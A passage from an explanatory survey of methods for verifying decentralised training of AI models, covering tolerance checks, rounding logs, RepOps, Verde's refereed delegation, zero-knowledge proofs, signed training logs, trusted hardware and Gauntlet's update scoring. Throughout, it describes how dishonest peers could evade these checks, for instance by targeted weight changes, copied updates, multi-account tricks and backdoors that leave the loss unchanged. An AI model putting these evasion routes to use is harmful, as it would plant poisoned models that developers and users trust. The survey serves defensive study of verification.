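| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Longer intervals require a larger distance tolerance, which lets the attacker change more without being detected. The memorisation test of Choi and colleagues didn't help either, as the attack still flipped 86% on Qwen3-4B. Testing the finished model is no substitute for these checks, because flipping ten chosen predictions on ResNet-152 lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

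These results are strong, but the attacker always pushed in a fixed direction and adjusted only the strength. It didn't search for changes that the gradient comparison is bad at detecting. The study also excluded attacks on the optimizer state. *OVIG* can save time by comparing a random sample of parameters. Using 200,000 of the 24.9 million parameters cut the time to compute the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.035, but a sample of less than 1% could miss a change in a handful of gradient values.

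The extra computing time and storage depend mainly on the length of the intervals. The researchers estimated both for a million steps on an RTX 4090, training only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. Five committee members each replayed 5% of the run. With 2,000 steps per interval, this added 14.3% to the computing time, and the provider had to store 46 GiB. With one step per interval, the total computing time was more than 16 times that of unverified training, and storage was 91 TiB. The 14.3% excludes the initial calibration. It also seems low, since five members who each repeat 5% of the steps redo a quarter of them in total. A network would be safer planning for at least 25% more computing time.

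### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the differences altogether. Their trainer and auditor both compute in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding differences between cards start in the last few digits of a 64-bit number, so rounding to 32 bits usually erases them.

Rounding fails to make two results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to one decimal place. The trainer gets 0.2501 and rounds up to 0.3, while the auditor gets 0.2499 and rounds down to 0.2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor then rounds up too.

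Copying the trainer's rounding direction can give the auditor the wrong result when a number is already close to its rounded value. If the trainer gets 0.3001 and the auditor gets 0.2999, both should end up at 0.3. The trainer gets there by rounding down, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 0.2. The trainer therefore writes "ignore" in the log for such numbers.

The researchers tested the method on three cards, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti, and every pairing produced identical weights. They trained the 23-million-parameter ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Compared with training without rounding or writing to disk, a training step took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If that baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic, the slowdown relative to normal training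 would be much greater, especially on consumer cards, which are typically slow at 64-bit work.

The logs are also large. Even compressed, they took up 91 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 18 MB for GPT-2. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as the strictest form of proof-of-learning requires, would have taken 2.78 GB per step, more than 140 times as much. But 18 MB is still a lot to upload for each step of a small model training on eight short pieces of text. If a peer trained GPT-2 for 30 steps per round, as peers did in the Covenant-72B run, its log would be 540 MB, more than the 468 MB that GPT-2's parameters take up at 32 bits.

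The auditor needed almost none of this information. It corrected only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones, so it recorded a decision for every number it rounded. Coarser rounding reduced the corrections further. With results rounded to 27 bits or fewer, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests and the models performed about as well, although training took longer.

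A dishonest trainer could put false rounding directions in the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't let the trainer plant a backdoor of its choice, because it can affect only a few numbers near rounding boundaries and must otherwise follow the prescribed training. They leave to future work a full analysis of what such a trainer could achieve.

### Fixing the order of operations

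RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, makes every machine add numbers in the same order. Arun and colleagues developed it for *Verde*, their procedure for settling disputes between machines, which the next section explains. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets a card compute many entries in parallel but adds the products within each entry one after another. All cards that follow the same arithmetic standard then get identical bits, so their results can be compared without a log or a tolerance.

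The library slows training because it can't use some of the card's parallel capacity. The researchers compared it on NVIDIA cards with PyTorch, a standard training library, running NVIDIA's optimized kernels. Both used 32-bit arithmetic.

| Task | Card | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion parameters) | T4 | 374% |
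| Training Llama (1 billion parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama (8 billion parameters) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

An overhead of 374% means that training takes almost five times as long, which can make it impractical for someone with a small card. The overhead for the one-billion-parameter model was much lower on the larger card. For large matrix multiplications alone, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the extra time: less than 30% in the introduction, 30–60% in the description of the method, and about 35% on the T4 and 60–70% on the consumer RTX 3090 in the measurements.

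Many developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so the slowdown compared with their usual setup would be larger than the table shows. Arun and colleagues say their approach can also work at lower precision, which they count as an advantage over rounding logs. But their implementation supports only 32 bits, because fewer cards follow the arithmetic standard at 16 bits. It also requires each machine to run the program on a single card. Averaging updates from many peers also involves addition, so the updates would have to be added in a fixed order to produce identical models.

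*Verde* also compares RepOps with the rounding logs, but attributes the 18 MB per step to the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues measured it on the 117-million-parameter version, so the logs for a large model would probably be a bigger problem than the comparison implies.

A newer method leaves the peer's software unchanged and has the checker reproduce the arithmetic of the peer's card. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) ran tests to work out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the units that handle matrix multiplication, round and order their additions. They could then reproduce the multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, for three generations of cards and for 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The peer keeps its fast kernels, but the checker has to repeat the work on a processor that is usually much slower. To repeat a whole training step, the checker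 must also match the other operations and the random numbers.

### Mixed hardware or prescribed software

A tolerance suits a network of mixed consumer hardware better, because peers can keep the kernels that run fastest on their own cards. *OVIG* provides the best evidence for this so far, including tests with both NVIDIA and AMD cards. Its tolerance limits still depend on honest calibration, and a peer with an unusual card could fail the check even if it did the work correctly.

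Rounding logs and RepOps both require prescribed software. An organiser can't see what a stranger's computer is running, but a peer that uses a different kernel will usually produce a different hash and fail an exact comparison. The organiser has to turn away people whose hardware can't run the software, or runs it too slowly to be useful. Exact comparison is therefore more practical for a smaller network of similar cards, or for checking a few disputed operations, where running five times slower adds little time overall.

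## How can a long computation be checked without repeating all of it?

When two machines return different results for the same training job, at least one of them is wrong. Repeating the whole job would show which, but would take as long as the job itself. A much weaker computer can find out which by locating the first operation on which the two machines disagree and repeating only that one. Other methods don't need a second machine, because the peer supplies a cryptographic proof, a protected log of its training steps or a certificate from its chip.

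### Refereed delegation

In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to two or more untrusted machines, called providers, and a referee settles any disagreement. The referee gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. The client's own laptop may be powerful enough to act as referee. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described the method for ordinary processor programs in 2013, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *Verde*.

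The method works because all the providers start from the same state. If two of them end in different states, there must be a first operation after which their states differed. At least one of them got that operation wrong, and the referee can find out which by repeating it.

A majority vote fails whenever most copies of a task go to colluders, while refereed delegation fails only if all of them do. If a share $\delta$ of providers collude and the client picks $k$ at random, the probability that all $k$ are colluders is $\delta^k$.

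| Share of colluders | Majority of three is wrong | All three providers collude |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

Even two providers and a referee do better than the vote. With 10% colluders, both providers are bad only 1% of the time.

If all the providers collude and return the same wrong result, no dispute arises and the referee accepts the result without checking anything. If they return different wrong results, the referee exposes every provider but one and accepts that one's result. Arun and colleagues call this an important limitation. They also warn that providers who all rent machines in one data centre may suffer the same fault. In an open network, an attacker can raise $\delta$ by opening more accounts.

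### Finding the first disagreement

Suppose both providers run a job of 100,000 training steps and publish a hash of their final state (the parameters and the optimizer state), and the hashes differ. With simple halving, the referee asks each provider for the hash of its state after step 50,000. If these match, the first disagreement is in the second half of the run, and otherwise it is in the first half. Each round halves the range, so 17 rounds are enough to find the first step where the providers disagree, since $2^{17} = 131{,}072$.

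A training step consists of many operators, which are single operations such as a matrix multiplication or an addition. If the step has 10,000 of them, the referee needs another 14 rounds to find the first one on which the providers disagree, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ is more than 10,000. After 31 rounds in total, the referee has narrowed the dispute from a billion operators to one.

*Verde* has the same two levels but fewer rounds, because a hash is only 32 bytes and sending a hundred at once is quicker than exchanging them one by one. But computing the hashes is slower. On the computer Arun and colleagues used, hashing the state of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took about 15 seconds, so doing this after each of 100,000 steps would take more than 17 days.

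The providers therefore save and hash their states only occasionally during the job, for instance every 1,000 steps. If their results differ, the referee finds the first pair of hashes that don't match. Both providers repeat the 1,000 steps leading up to that point and hash every tenth state, then repeat ten steps and hash each one. This takes three exchanges. With $N$ checkpoints at each level, the share of the job that each provider repeats is

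$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{1}{N^3}+\dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

which is about 1% for 100 checkpoints and 5% for 20. The drawback of more checkpoints is storage. The parameters of the eight-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB at 32 bits each, so 100 copies need 3.2 TB. A provider also needs the optimizer state to resume training, and with Adam, a common optimizer, that is twice as large as the parameters. The full checkpoints would take up nearly 10 TB.

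### Holding providers to their records

A dishonest provider might give one account of a step in the first search and a different one in the second. *Verde* prevents this with a Merkle tree, the structure that *PoGO* uses to commit to a model. For every operator in a step, the provider writes a record containing the operation, its connections to other operators, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hashes of these records form the leaves of the tree, and its root serves as the hash of the step. When the providers later send their lists of leaves, the referee recomputes the root from each list. If the recomputed root differs from the one the provider gave earlier, the provider has changed its record.

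The referee then compares the two lists, finds the first leaf that differs and asks both providers for the full record behind it. If the records name different operations or connections, the referee only has to look at the model's specification to see which is right.

If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back. An input that came from an earlier operator must match the output in that operator's record, which both providers have already agreed on. An input that came from the state at the start of the step must belong to the tree for that state. A provider can show this by sending the neighbouring hashes on the path from the leaf to the root. For a tree with 10,000 leaves, that takes 14 hashes. Nobody can feasibly construct such a path for a false value.

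The referee runs an operator only if the records agree on its inputs but not on its output. It gets the inputs from the providers. The largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers, and it can be split into smaller operations that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that judging one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing and communication needed to run the model.

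This works only if honest machines produce identical bits, so the providers and the referee use RepOps, the library from the previous section. A network would also need a deadline for each answer, because a provider that is about to lose has an incentive to stop replying.

### What *Verde* costs and where it runs

Most of the computing goes into running the job twice with slower software. With the RepOps overheads from the previous section, training two copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary 32-bit run on an A100, and 9.5 times as much on a T4. Arun and colleagues also built the dispute procedure, but they benchmarked only RepOps, and the figures for repeated steps are calculations.

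RepOps works only on a single card, so an open network could use it to check a peer's local training steps only if the model fits on one card. Even an A100 with 80 GB didn't have enough memory to train the eight-billion-parameter model at 32 bits, so the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. Checking a pipeline spread over several peers would require a multi-card version, which the researchers leave to future work. A blockchain program could act as the referee, but Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

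Gensyn, the company behind *Verde*, says it uses the system to verify evaluations rather than a training run among strangers. According to its blog post *Verde Verification System In Production*, *Verde* and RepOps run in Judge, a system that lets outsiders verify a model's judgements in a prediction market.

The post also describes a version for training that requires less computation. One provider does the entire job and saves checkpoints, and a second repeats one randomly chosen interval. Because this is a spot check and Gensyn relies on penalties far larger than the payment for the job to deter cheating, the limits of spot checks and stakes described earlier apply here.

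### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof lets one peer convince anybody that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data behind it. A peer that cheats has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions and doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer. It also doesn't require a second provider.

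In training, the peer might prove that its new parameters result from running the agreed program for one step, starting from parameters and data whose hashes it has published. This is very strong evidence that the peer followed the program. But the proof covers only the computation, so it doesn't rule out poisoned data.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a computation without redoing it. Freivalds' algorithm, a simple test for matrix multiplication, shows how this is possible. To check the claim that $AB = C$, the checker picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether $A(Br) = Cr$. For example, take

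$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sides equal $(41, 93)$. If a peer had claimed 23 instead of 22, the first entry on the right-hand side would be 42. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. The checker must choose $r$ after the peer has committed to $C$, or the peer could arrange errors that cancel.

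Most proof systems for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which also relies on random challenges. It checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the peer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The peer also commits to the weights and all the intermediate values, so the checker can verify a few of them without receiving the rest.

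### How far proofs of training have come

Anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds or seconds, but producing it is slow. Xia and colleagues explain that graphics cards are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The proof must also cover every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model took 2.9 TB of memory in total, which fitted on an 80 GB card only because the program handled one layer at a time.

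Proving that training was done correctly is harder than proving that a model gave a certain answer. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, training runs for a long time, often involves random choices and carries a state from each step to the next. *zkDL* (2023) presents an early proof system for training steps, which its authors believed was the first to work on networks with millions of parameters. Kaizen, published in 2024, made it easier to combine the proofs of many steps.

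Work on language models has since concentrated on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. VeriLoRA (2026) proves that a single LoRA training step was carried out correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also combines the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. The method of Liang and colleagues, discussed in the first section, proves only the finished model's score, not the training steps.

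| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Main operations in scoring one text sequence | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds |

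The systems ran on different hardware with different amounts of data per step, so the table doesn't show which is fastest. Akgül and colleagues' figures are hard to interpret without a model size.

VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. If a peer fine-tuned the largest model for 30 steps, the training would take several seconds and the proofs about two hours. A network could require proofs of only randomly chosen steps, but proving 1% of them would still take ten times as much computing as the training. To keep the extra computing to 10%, it could require proofs of only one step in 10,000, and a peer with 300 wrong steps would then escape detection 97% of the time.

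Proof systems also generally use whole or fixed-point numbers, while graphics cards train with floating-point numbers and round after each operation. A peer would have to train using the proof system's arithmetic, or the proof would describe a slightly different computation from the one the peer ran. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

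Proofs are most attractive when the data has to stay private, since neither a referee nor a second provider needs to see it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first proves that a committed model came from training on a committed dataset. Auditors can later request other calculations, along with proofs that the developer did them correctly. Auditors could ask how often a known trigger phrase appears in the hidden data, but this wouldn't help with unknown triggers.

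### A blueprint for very large training runs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that proofs could work even for the largest models. They have in mind an auditor who supervises a big developer under a law or treaty. The paper presents a design with cost estimates, but nobody has built the full system yet.

The developer would first publish hashes of its training procedure, data and initial weights. During the run, it would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at each step and keep the weights from recent steps. For a model with 405 billion parameters, 100 saved steps take up 81 TB. A device under the auditor's control would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so the developer couldn't invent records of a run that never took place.

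When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own graphics cards. The developer then proves that values the auditor chooses at random match the published hashes and follow correctly from their inputs. The proof is produced by a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. This virtual machine follows the graphics card's rounding rules, so the proof covers the computation that actually took place.

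This choice rules out Freivalds' shortcut, because $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ round differently even when $C$ is right. The design instead checks individual entries of each matrix. If it checks 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing a change to 1% of the matrix is about one in $10^{20}$, but a change to one entry in a million would go undetected more than 99% of the time. The method is therefore much better at detecting skipped work than a small, targeted alteration.

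Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2–10% to the cost of training. Making the cards produce identical results every time accounts for most of the increase, 1.6–8.2%. That range comes from a seven-billion-parameter model on eight cards, and the paper applies it to a model almost 60 times larger. Some ways of splitting a model across cards would add more to the cost until somebody writes better software for them.

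The 2–10% excludes producing the proofs. Under the paper's assumptions, a proof for one step involves 26 trillion constraints (the equations that the proof must satisfy), and 1,024 graphics cards can together handle about a billion per second, so one proof would take them around seven hours. The researchers expect the proofs to take a fraction of a percent of the training budget in total, which would require the auditor to select few steps.

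The researchers think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest concerns the backward pass, which computes the gradients during training. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in a card's own floating-point arithmetic for a complete language model, and the researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if they found a fundamental obstacle to doing so. Another problem is that forcing identical results slows the backward pass of the attention layers by 23–82%.

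Hardware faults also complicate checking. By the paper's estimate, a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 silent data corruptions, and an attacker could try to pass off deliberate changes as such faults. The design also needs a trusted device on the connections between machines, which would be an obstacle for an open network. It doesn't yet cover training across several data centres or across several hundred homes.

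### A signed log on the trainer's machine

Training Witnesses, a system by Liu and Sharma, replays a random 1% of steps and does most of its checking on the trainer's own machine. A program running alongside the training keeps a signed log. For every step, it records fingerprints of the data, the parameters and the optimizer state before and after the update. A hash of these entries determines whether the program replays the step, so the trainer has to commit to the result before learning whether it will be checked.

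Each log entry includes a hash of the one before it and carries a signature from a key the program uses only once, so a trainer can't rewrite an earlier entry. Anyone can later check the log from start to finish without repeating the training.

Hashing all the parameters of a large model at every step would be slow, so the program first compresses them. It multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, randomly drawn matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, and hashes the product $\theta Q$. This makes a change to only a few weights difficult to hide. If a row of $\theta$ has two weights and $Q$ is the single column $(0.6, 0.8)$, raising the first weight by 0.4 adds 0.24 to the product, and the trainer must lower the second weight by 0.3 to cancel this out. In general, if $Q$ has $l$ columns, any change to a row that leaves its product the same must alter at least $l+1$ weights.

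When the program replays a step, it compares the fingerprint, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen parameter. Liu and Sharma prove that if a change leaves the fingerprint intact and affects $m$ of $n$ parameters, the chance of detecting it in one step is at least $p\,m/n$, where $p$ is the share of steps replayed. If $p$ is 1% and the change affects 42 of two billion parameters, the guaranteed chance is only about one in five billion. The proof therefore guarantees almost no protection against an attacker who alters a few weights in proportions that leave the fingerprint unchanged.

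In practice, such an attack appears to be much harder. Liu and Sharma searched for changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its predictions on chosen text without affecting its ordinary predictions or its fingerprint. Every change they report was detectable from the fingerprint, and changes with a large effect on the chosen text also damaged the model's ordinary predictions. This is encouraging, but the model was small and the attackers were the system's own designers.

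The log also contains hashes of short, overlapping passages of the training text. Anyone who has a passage can look up whether the model trained on it, which is useful for finding test questions in the training data. A checker would already have to know the wording of poisoned text to search for it this way.

The whole system depends on the obfuscated program that signs the log. Liu and Sharma say a zero-knowledge virtual machine could replace it and provide a cryptographic guarantee, but they chose obfuscation for speed. They call the protection of the surrounding Python code best-effort. A verifier must also accept only one attempt per run, because otherwise a trainer could restart until the random draw missed all the bad steps.

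Its low overhead may not carry over to home computers either. The slowdown of at most 19% came from tests on two data-centre cards, which could copy data for the log while they waited for each other. A peer training on a single gaming card does not have these pauses.

### Trusted hardware

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program runs out of reach of the computer's owner. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running there, and a network could check that this program matches its official software. In the Agora run, the operator had no privileged way to confirm that a machine was still doing its work after it had joined, and an attestation would provide one.

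The chip runs the training program directly and doesn't have to prove every operation. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, but note that users must trust both the manufacturer and the protected environment. Akgül and colleagues argue that trusted hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a trainer used or whether its updates followed the rules.

Gensyn, which promotes a rival method, points out that researchers found several vulnerabilities in early versions. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key, for example, can issue attestations for software that never ran on it. The risk is greater in an open network than in a guarded data centre, because the attacker has the chip at home and can take as long as they like. Most graphics cards also lack the feature, so a network that required it would exclude many of its intended contributors.

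## Can an update be judged without repeating the work?

A validator can also test whether a peer's update improves the model, without checking how the peer produced it. This takes much less computation than repeating the training, and small differences between graphics cards don't matter because the validator doesn't compare the update with a result of its own. Gauntlet, the scoring system of Lidin and colleagues, works this way. In a pipeline, no peer has an update for the whole model, so a validator has to look for anomalies in the values that peers pass on.

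### Why Gauntlet lets peers change the recipe

Peers who are paid for good updates have a reason to improve on the prescribed recipe, for instance by finding a learning rate that suits their batch size. Lidin and colleagues object that proof-of-learning and *Verde* do not allow such improvements, because both check whether a peer followed the prescribed computation.

If peers can choose their own methods, no single update is correct, so a validator can no longer prove that a peer cheated. It can only rank the peer against the others.

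### The loss before and after

At the end of each round, peers have a short window in which to upload their updates to cloud storage. The validator picks a few peers at random. For each one, it measures the shared model's loss on a random sample $D$ of the training data, applies that peer's update alone and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

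If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.988, the score is 0.012. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

The factor $\beta$ is a fraction of the current learning rate. A single peer's update is noisier than the average of many, and Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps led to more negative scores and inconsistent rankings. Unlike the formula, their pseudocode moves every parameter by the full learning rate and takes only the sign from the peer's update. The two versions could rank the same peers differently.

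Suppose a validator tests each update on 8,000 tokens of random text and 8,000 tokens of text assigned to the peer. (Tokens here are words or parts of words, not the crypto tokens that peers earn.) To measure the loss before and after the update, the validator processes 32,000 tokens, but it skips the backward pass, which takes up about two thirds of the computation in training. If the peer trained on 400,000 tokens, the check takes about 3% as much computation as the training.

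A peer's score varies a lot from round to round, even if its method never changes. Suppose peer A would score 0.012 in one round and 0.003 in the next, while the weaker peer B would score 0.008 and 0.001. If the validator tests only B in the first round and only A in the second, B looks better. Gauntlet therefore ranks peers only against others tested in the same round, and feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating rises when it beats others and falls when it loses to them, as in chess, so the validator can compare peers it has rarely or never tested together.

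### Telling trained updates from copied ones

A copied update scores as well as the original. To expose copying, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text every round, which the peer must include in its training. An update normally helps most on the text that produced it. The validator therefore calculates the loss score twice, on the assigned text and on random text, and keeps a running average of which one was higher:

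$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p^{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_p^{\text{random}}\big)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. If the sign is +1 80% of the time, $\mu_p$ settles around $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A copier's update came from someone else's text, so both signs are about equally likely and $\mu_p$ stays near zero.

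A copier's $\mu_p$ doesn't stay at exactly zero, though. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, chance alone would give it a standard deviation of about 0.23. A larger $\gamma$ reduces this noise but also makes the average slower to reflect a change in a peer's behaviour. In Covenant-72B, the assigned portions of text could also overlap, which would make a copied update harder to recognise when the copier and the copied peer had some of the same text.

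Using only the sign also creates a loophole, because a tiny advantage on the assigned text counts as much as a large one. A lazy peer could copy a good update and train it on its own assigned text just long enough to change the sign. Someone with ten accounts could train one update on all ten assigned portions and submit it ten times. That person would have done real work, but would be paid for it ten times and counted ten times in the average. Lidin and colleagues don't report testing either trick.

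### From a score to a place in the average

Testing the loss takes too long to do for everyone each round, so Gauntlet also has quick checks for a larger group. The validator looks for updates that are missing, outside the upload window or in the wrong format. It also checks whether peers are working from the current model. Each peer sends two parameter values from every tensor (a block of parameters), and the validator compares these $N$ values with its own:

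$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{peer}}\right|$$

In the 1.2B run, each round moved every parameter up or down by the learning rate $\alpha$. If a peer misses three rounds and a parameter moves the same way each time, the difference is $3\alpha$, which contributes 3 to the average. The limit is 3, but movements in opposite directions cancel, so if the directions were completely random, a peer could fall about 14 rounds behind before its average reached the limit. The check can also miss a dishonest peer, because the updates in the average are public and a peer can work out the right values without training anything.

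Each failed quick check multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of it. The validator multiplies $\mu_p$ by the peer's rating to get its final score, and divides the payment as follows:

$$\text{share}_p = \frac{(\text{score}_p - \text{lowest score})^2}{\sum_k(\text{score}_k - \text{lowest score})^2}$$

Here is an example with invented ratings:

| Peer | Rating | $\mu_p$ | Score | Share of payment |
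|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trains on extra text | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 58.6% |
| B, follows the standard recipe | 25 | 0.6 | 15 | 40.7% |
| C, copies A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D, often out of date | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.7% |

A's score is 20% higher than B's, but its payment is 44% higher because payment depends on the square of the score. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage someone with ten graphics cards to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

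The $G$ peers with the highest scores each get a weight of $1/G$ in the average, and the rest get zero. With $G=2$, only A and B would change the model in this example. The validator runs the quick checks on the current top peers every round, so a peer that goes offline soon loses its place.

### Oversized updates

A peer can earn a good score and then send one enormous update before the validator tests it again. If the network has 25 peers and the validator tests five per round, a peer that turns malicious goes an average of four rounds before its next loss test, and its score may keep it in the top group for longer.

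Lidin and colleagues therefore divide each update by its norm (its overall length) before averaging, so all updates have the same length. In the earlier five-peer example, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100 become 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, and their average is 0.6 instead of −19.2. The 1.2B run then kept only the sign of each averaged value, so no update could move a parameter by more than the learning rate. In simulations where every peer cooperated, normalising the updates did not affect convergence.

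Covenant-72B scales updates relative to the median norm for the same reason. Normalisation is especially important if the validator scores only the signs, as in the pseudocode, because multiplying an update by 1,000 then doesn't change its score.

Updates of equal length can still have unequal influence on individual values. An honest update of length 1 spread evenly over a million values has a magnitude of 0.001 in each. An attacker who puts the entire length into one value can outweigh 14 such peers on it. Norm scaling also leaves an update's direction unchanged, so a bad update can still push the model the wrong way with the full weight of one peer.

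### Two open training runs

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The validators tested five peers per round, and the average included the updates from the 15 peers with the highest scores. Participants got a script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but they could change it, and a single H100 data-centre card had time to process more.

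In the first half of the open run, the loss fell faster than in a comparison run with 15 conventional peers. The researchers took this as a sign that participants were processing more text or tuning their settings for quick improvements. By the end, both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and differed by half a percentage point or less on two other tests. The open run had used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens and the comparison 120 billion, so any extra text may have helped little. Paying participants for an immediate drop in the loss may also encourage settings that help less over a whole run.

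Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was much larger. Peers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anybody could join without approval, but each peer was expected to have at least eight B200 cards, expensive data-centre hardware that few people own. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peer identities over the run. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 contributed to the model, with the number of contributors capped at 20.

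Repeating a peer's work exactly would have been awkward in this run, even if every peer had followed the same recipe. To save bandwidth, peers sent only 64 of every 4,096 values. They reduced the rest by 5% and added them to the same values in the next round, so an unsent 0.30 would add 0.285. Repeating one round would therefore require the peer's private record of unsent values as well as its data, while the loss test needs only the peer's update.

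The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This was slightly more than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens and released in 2023. The model did worse than Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, with 80.6% against 84.3%. These results are good evidence that a large open run can produce a usable model, but they don't measure how well Gauntlet detects bad updates.

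On average, 7.5 submissions per round, or 31%, were left out of the model. Lidin and colleagues mention low quality, failed checks and suspected copying as reasons. But the network also deliberately kept spare peers to replace any that dropped out. Even if every submission had been perfect, the cap of 20 would have excluded at least 4.4 per round on average.

Nobody has published which of the excluded updates were bad, or whether any bad ones got in. A validator that rejects seven of 24 honest peers at random could produce the same good model and participation figures as one that rejects exactly the seven attackers among 24 peers. To measure detection, the organisers would have to plant known bad peers and count how many the validator rejects.

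In a simulation in the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues compared a standard peer with one that processed twice as much text and one that was three rounds behind. The three peers' ratings soon diverged, but none of the peers was trying to deceive the validator. A good loss score is also weak evidence that an update has no backdoor, because a backdoor can leave the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

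### The validator with the most stake

Several validators can score the peers in Gauntlet, and Bittensor combines their scores to set the payments. But in the 1.2B run, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of top peers and the saved copies of the model for newcomers.

A dishonest validator in this position could keep honest peers out or let an accomplice in. It could also give newcomers an altered model, although existing peers could detect this by comparing it with their own copies. A large stake gives the validator something to lose, but anyone with enough money can acquire the largest stake. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could spread both tasks over several validators.

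The updates are public, so other participants could repeat the loss tests to check the rankings. They would need the same data samples, and hardware that can run the model. For a model with 72 billion parameters, many contributors to a network of home computers wouldn't have that hardware.

### Typical messages in a pipeline

In a pipeline, the loss at the end depends on every peer along the route, so a bad loss doesn't show which peer caused it. SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues published in March 2026, instead checks each message between stages without repeating any of the peers' work. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages and receive all the activations and activation gradients.

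Peers in the same stage process different pieces of text, so their messages shouldn't match. The verifier only tests whether a message looks typical for that stage. It keeps a running average of earlier messages:

$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_t^{(r)}$$

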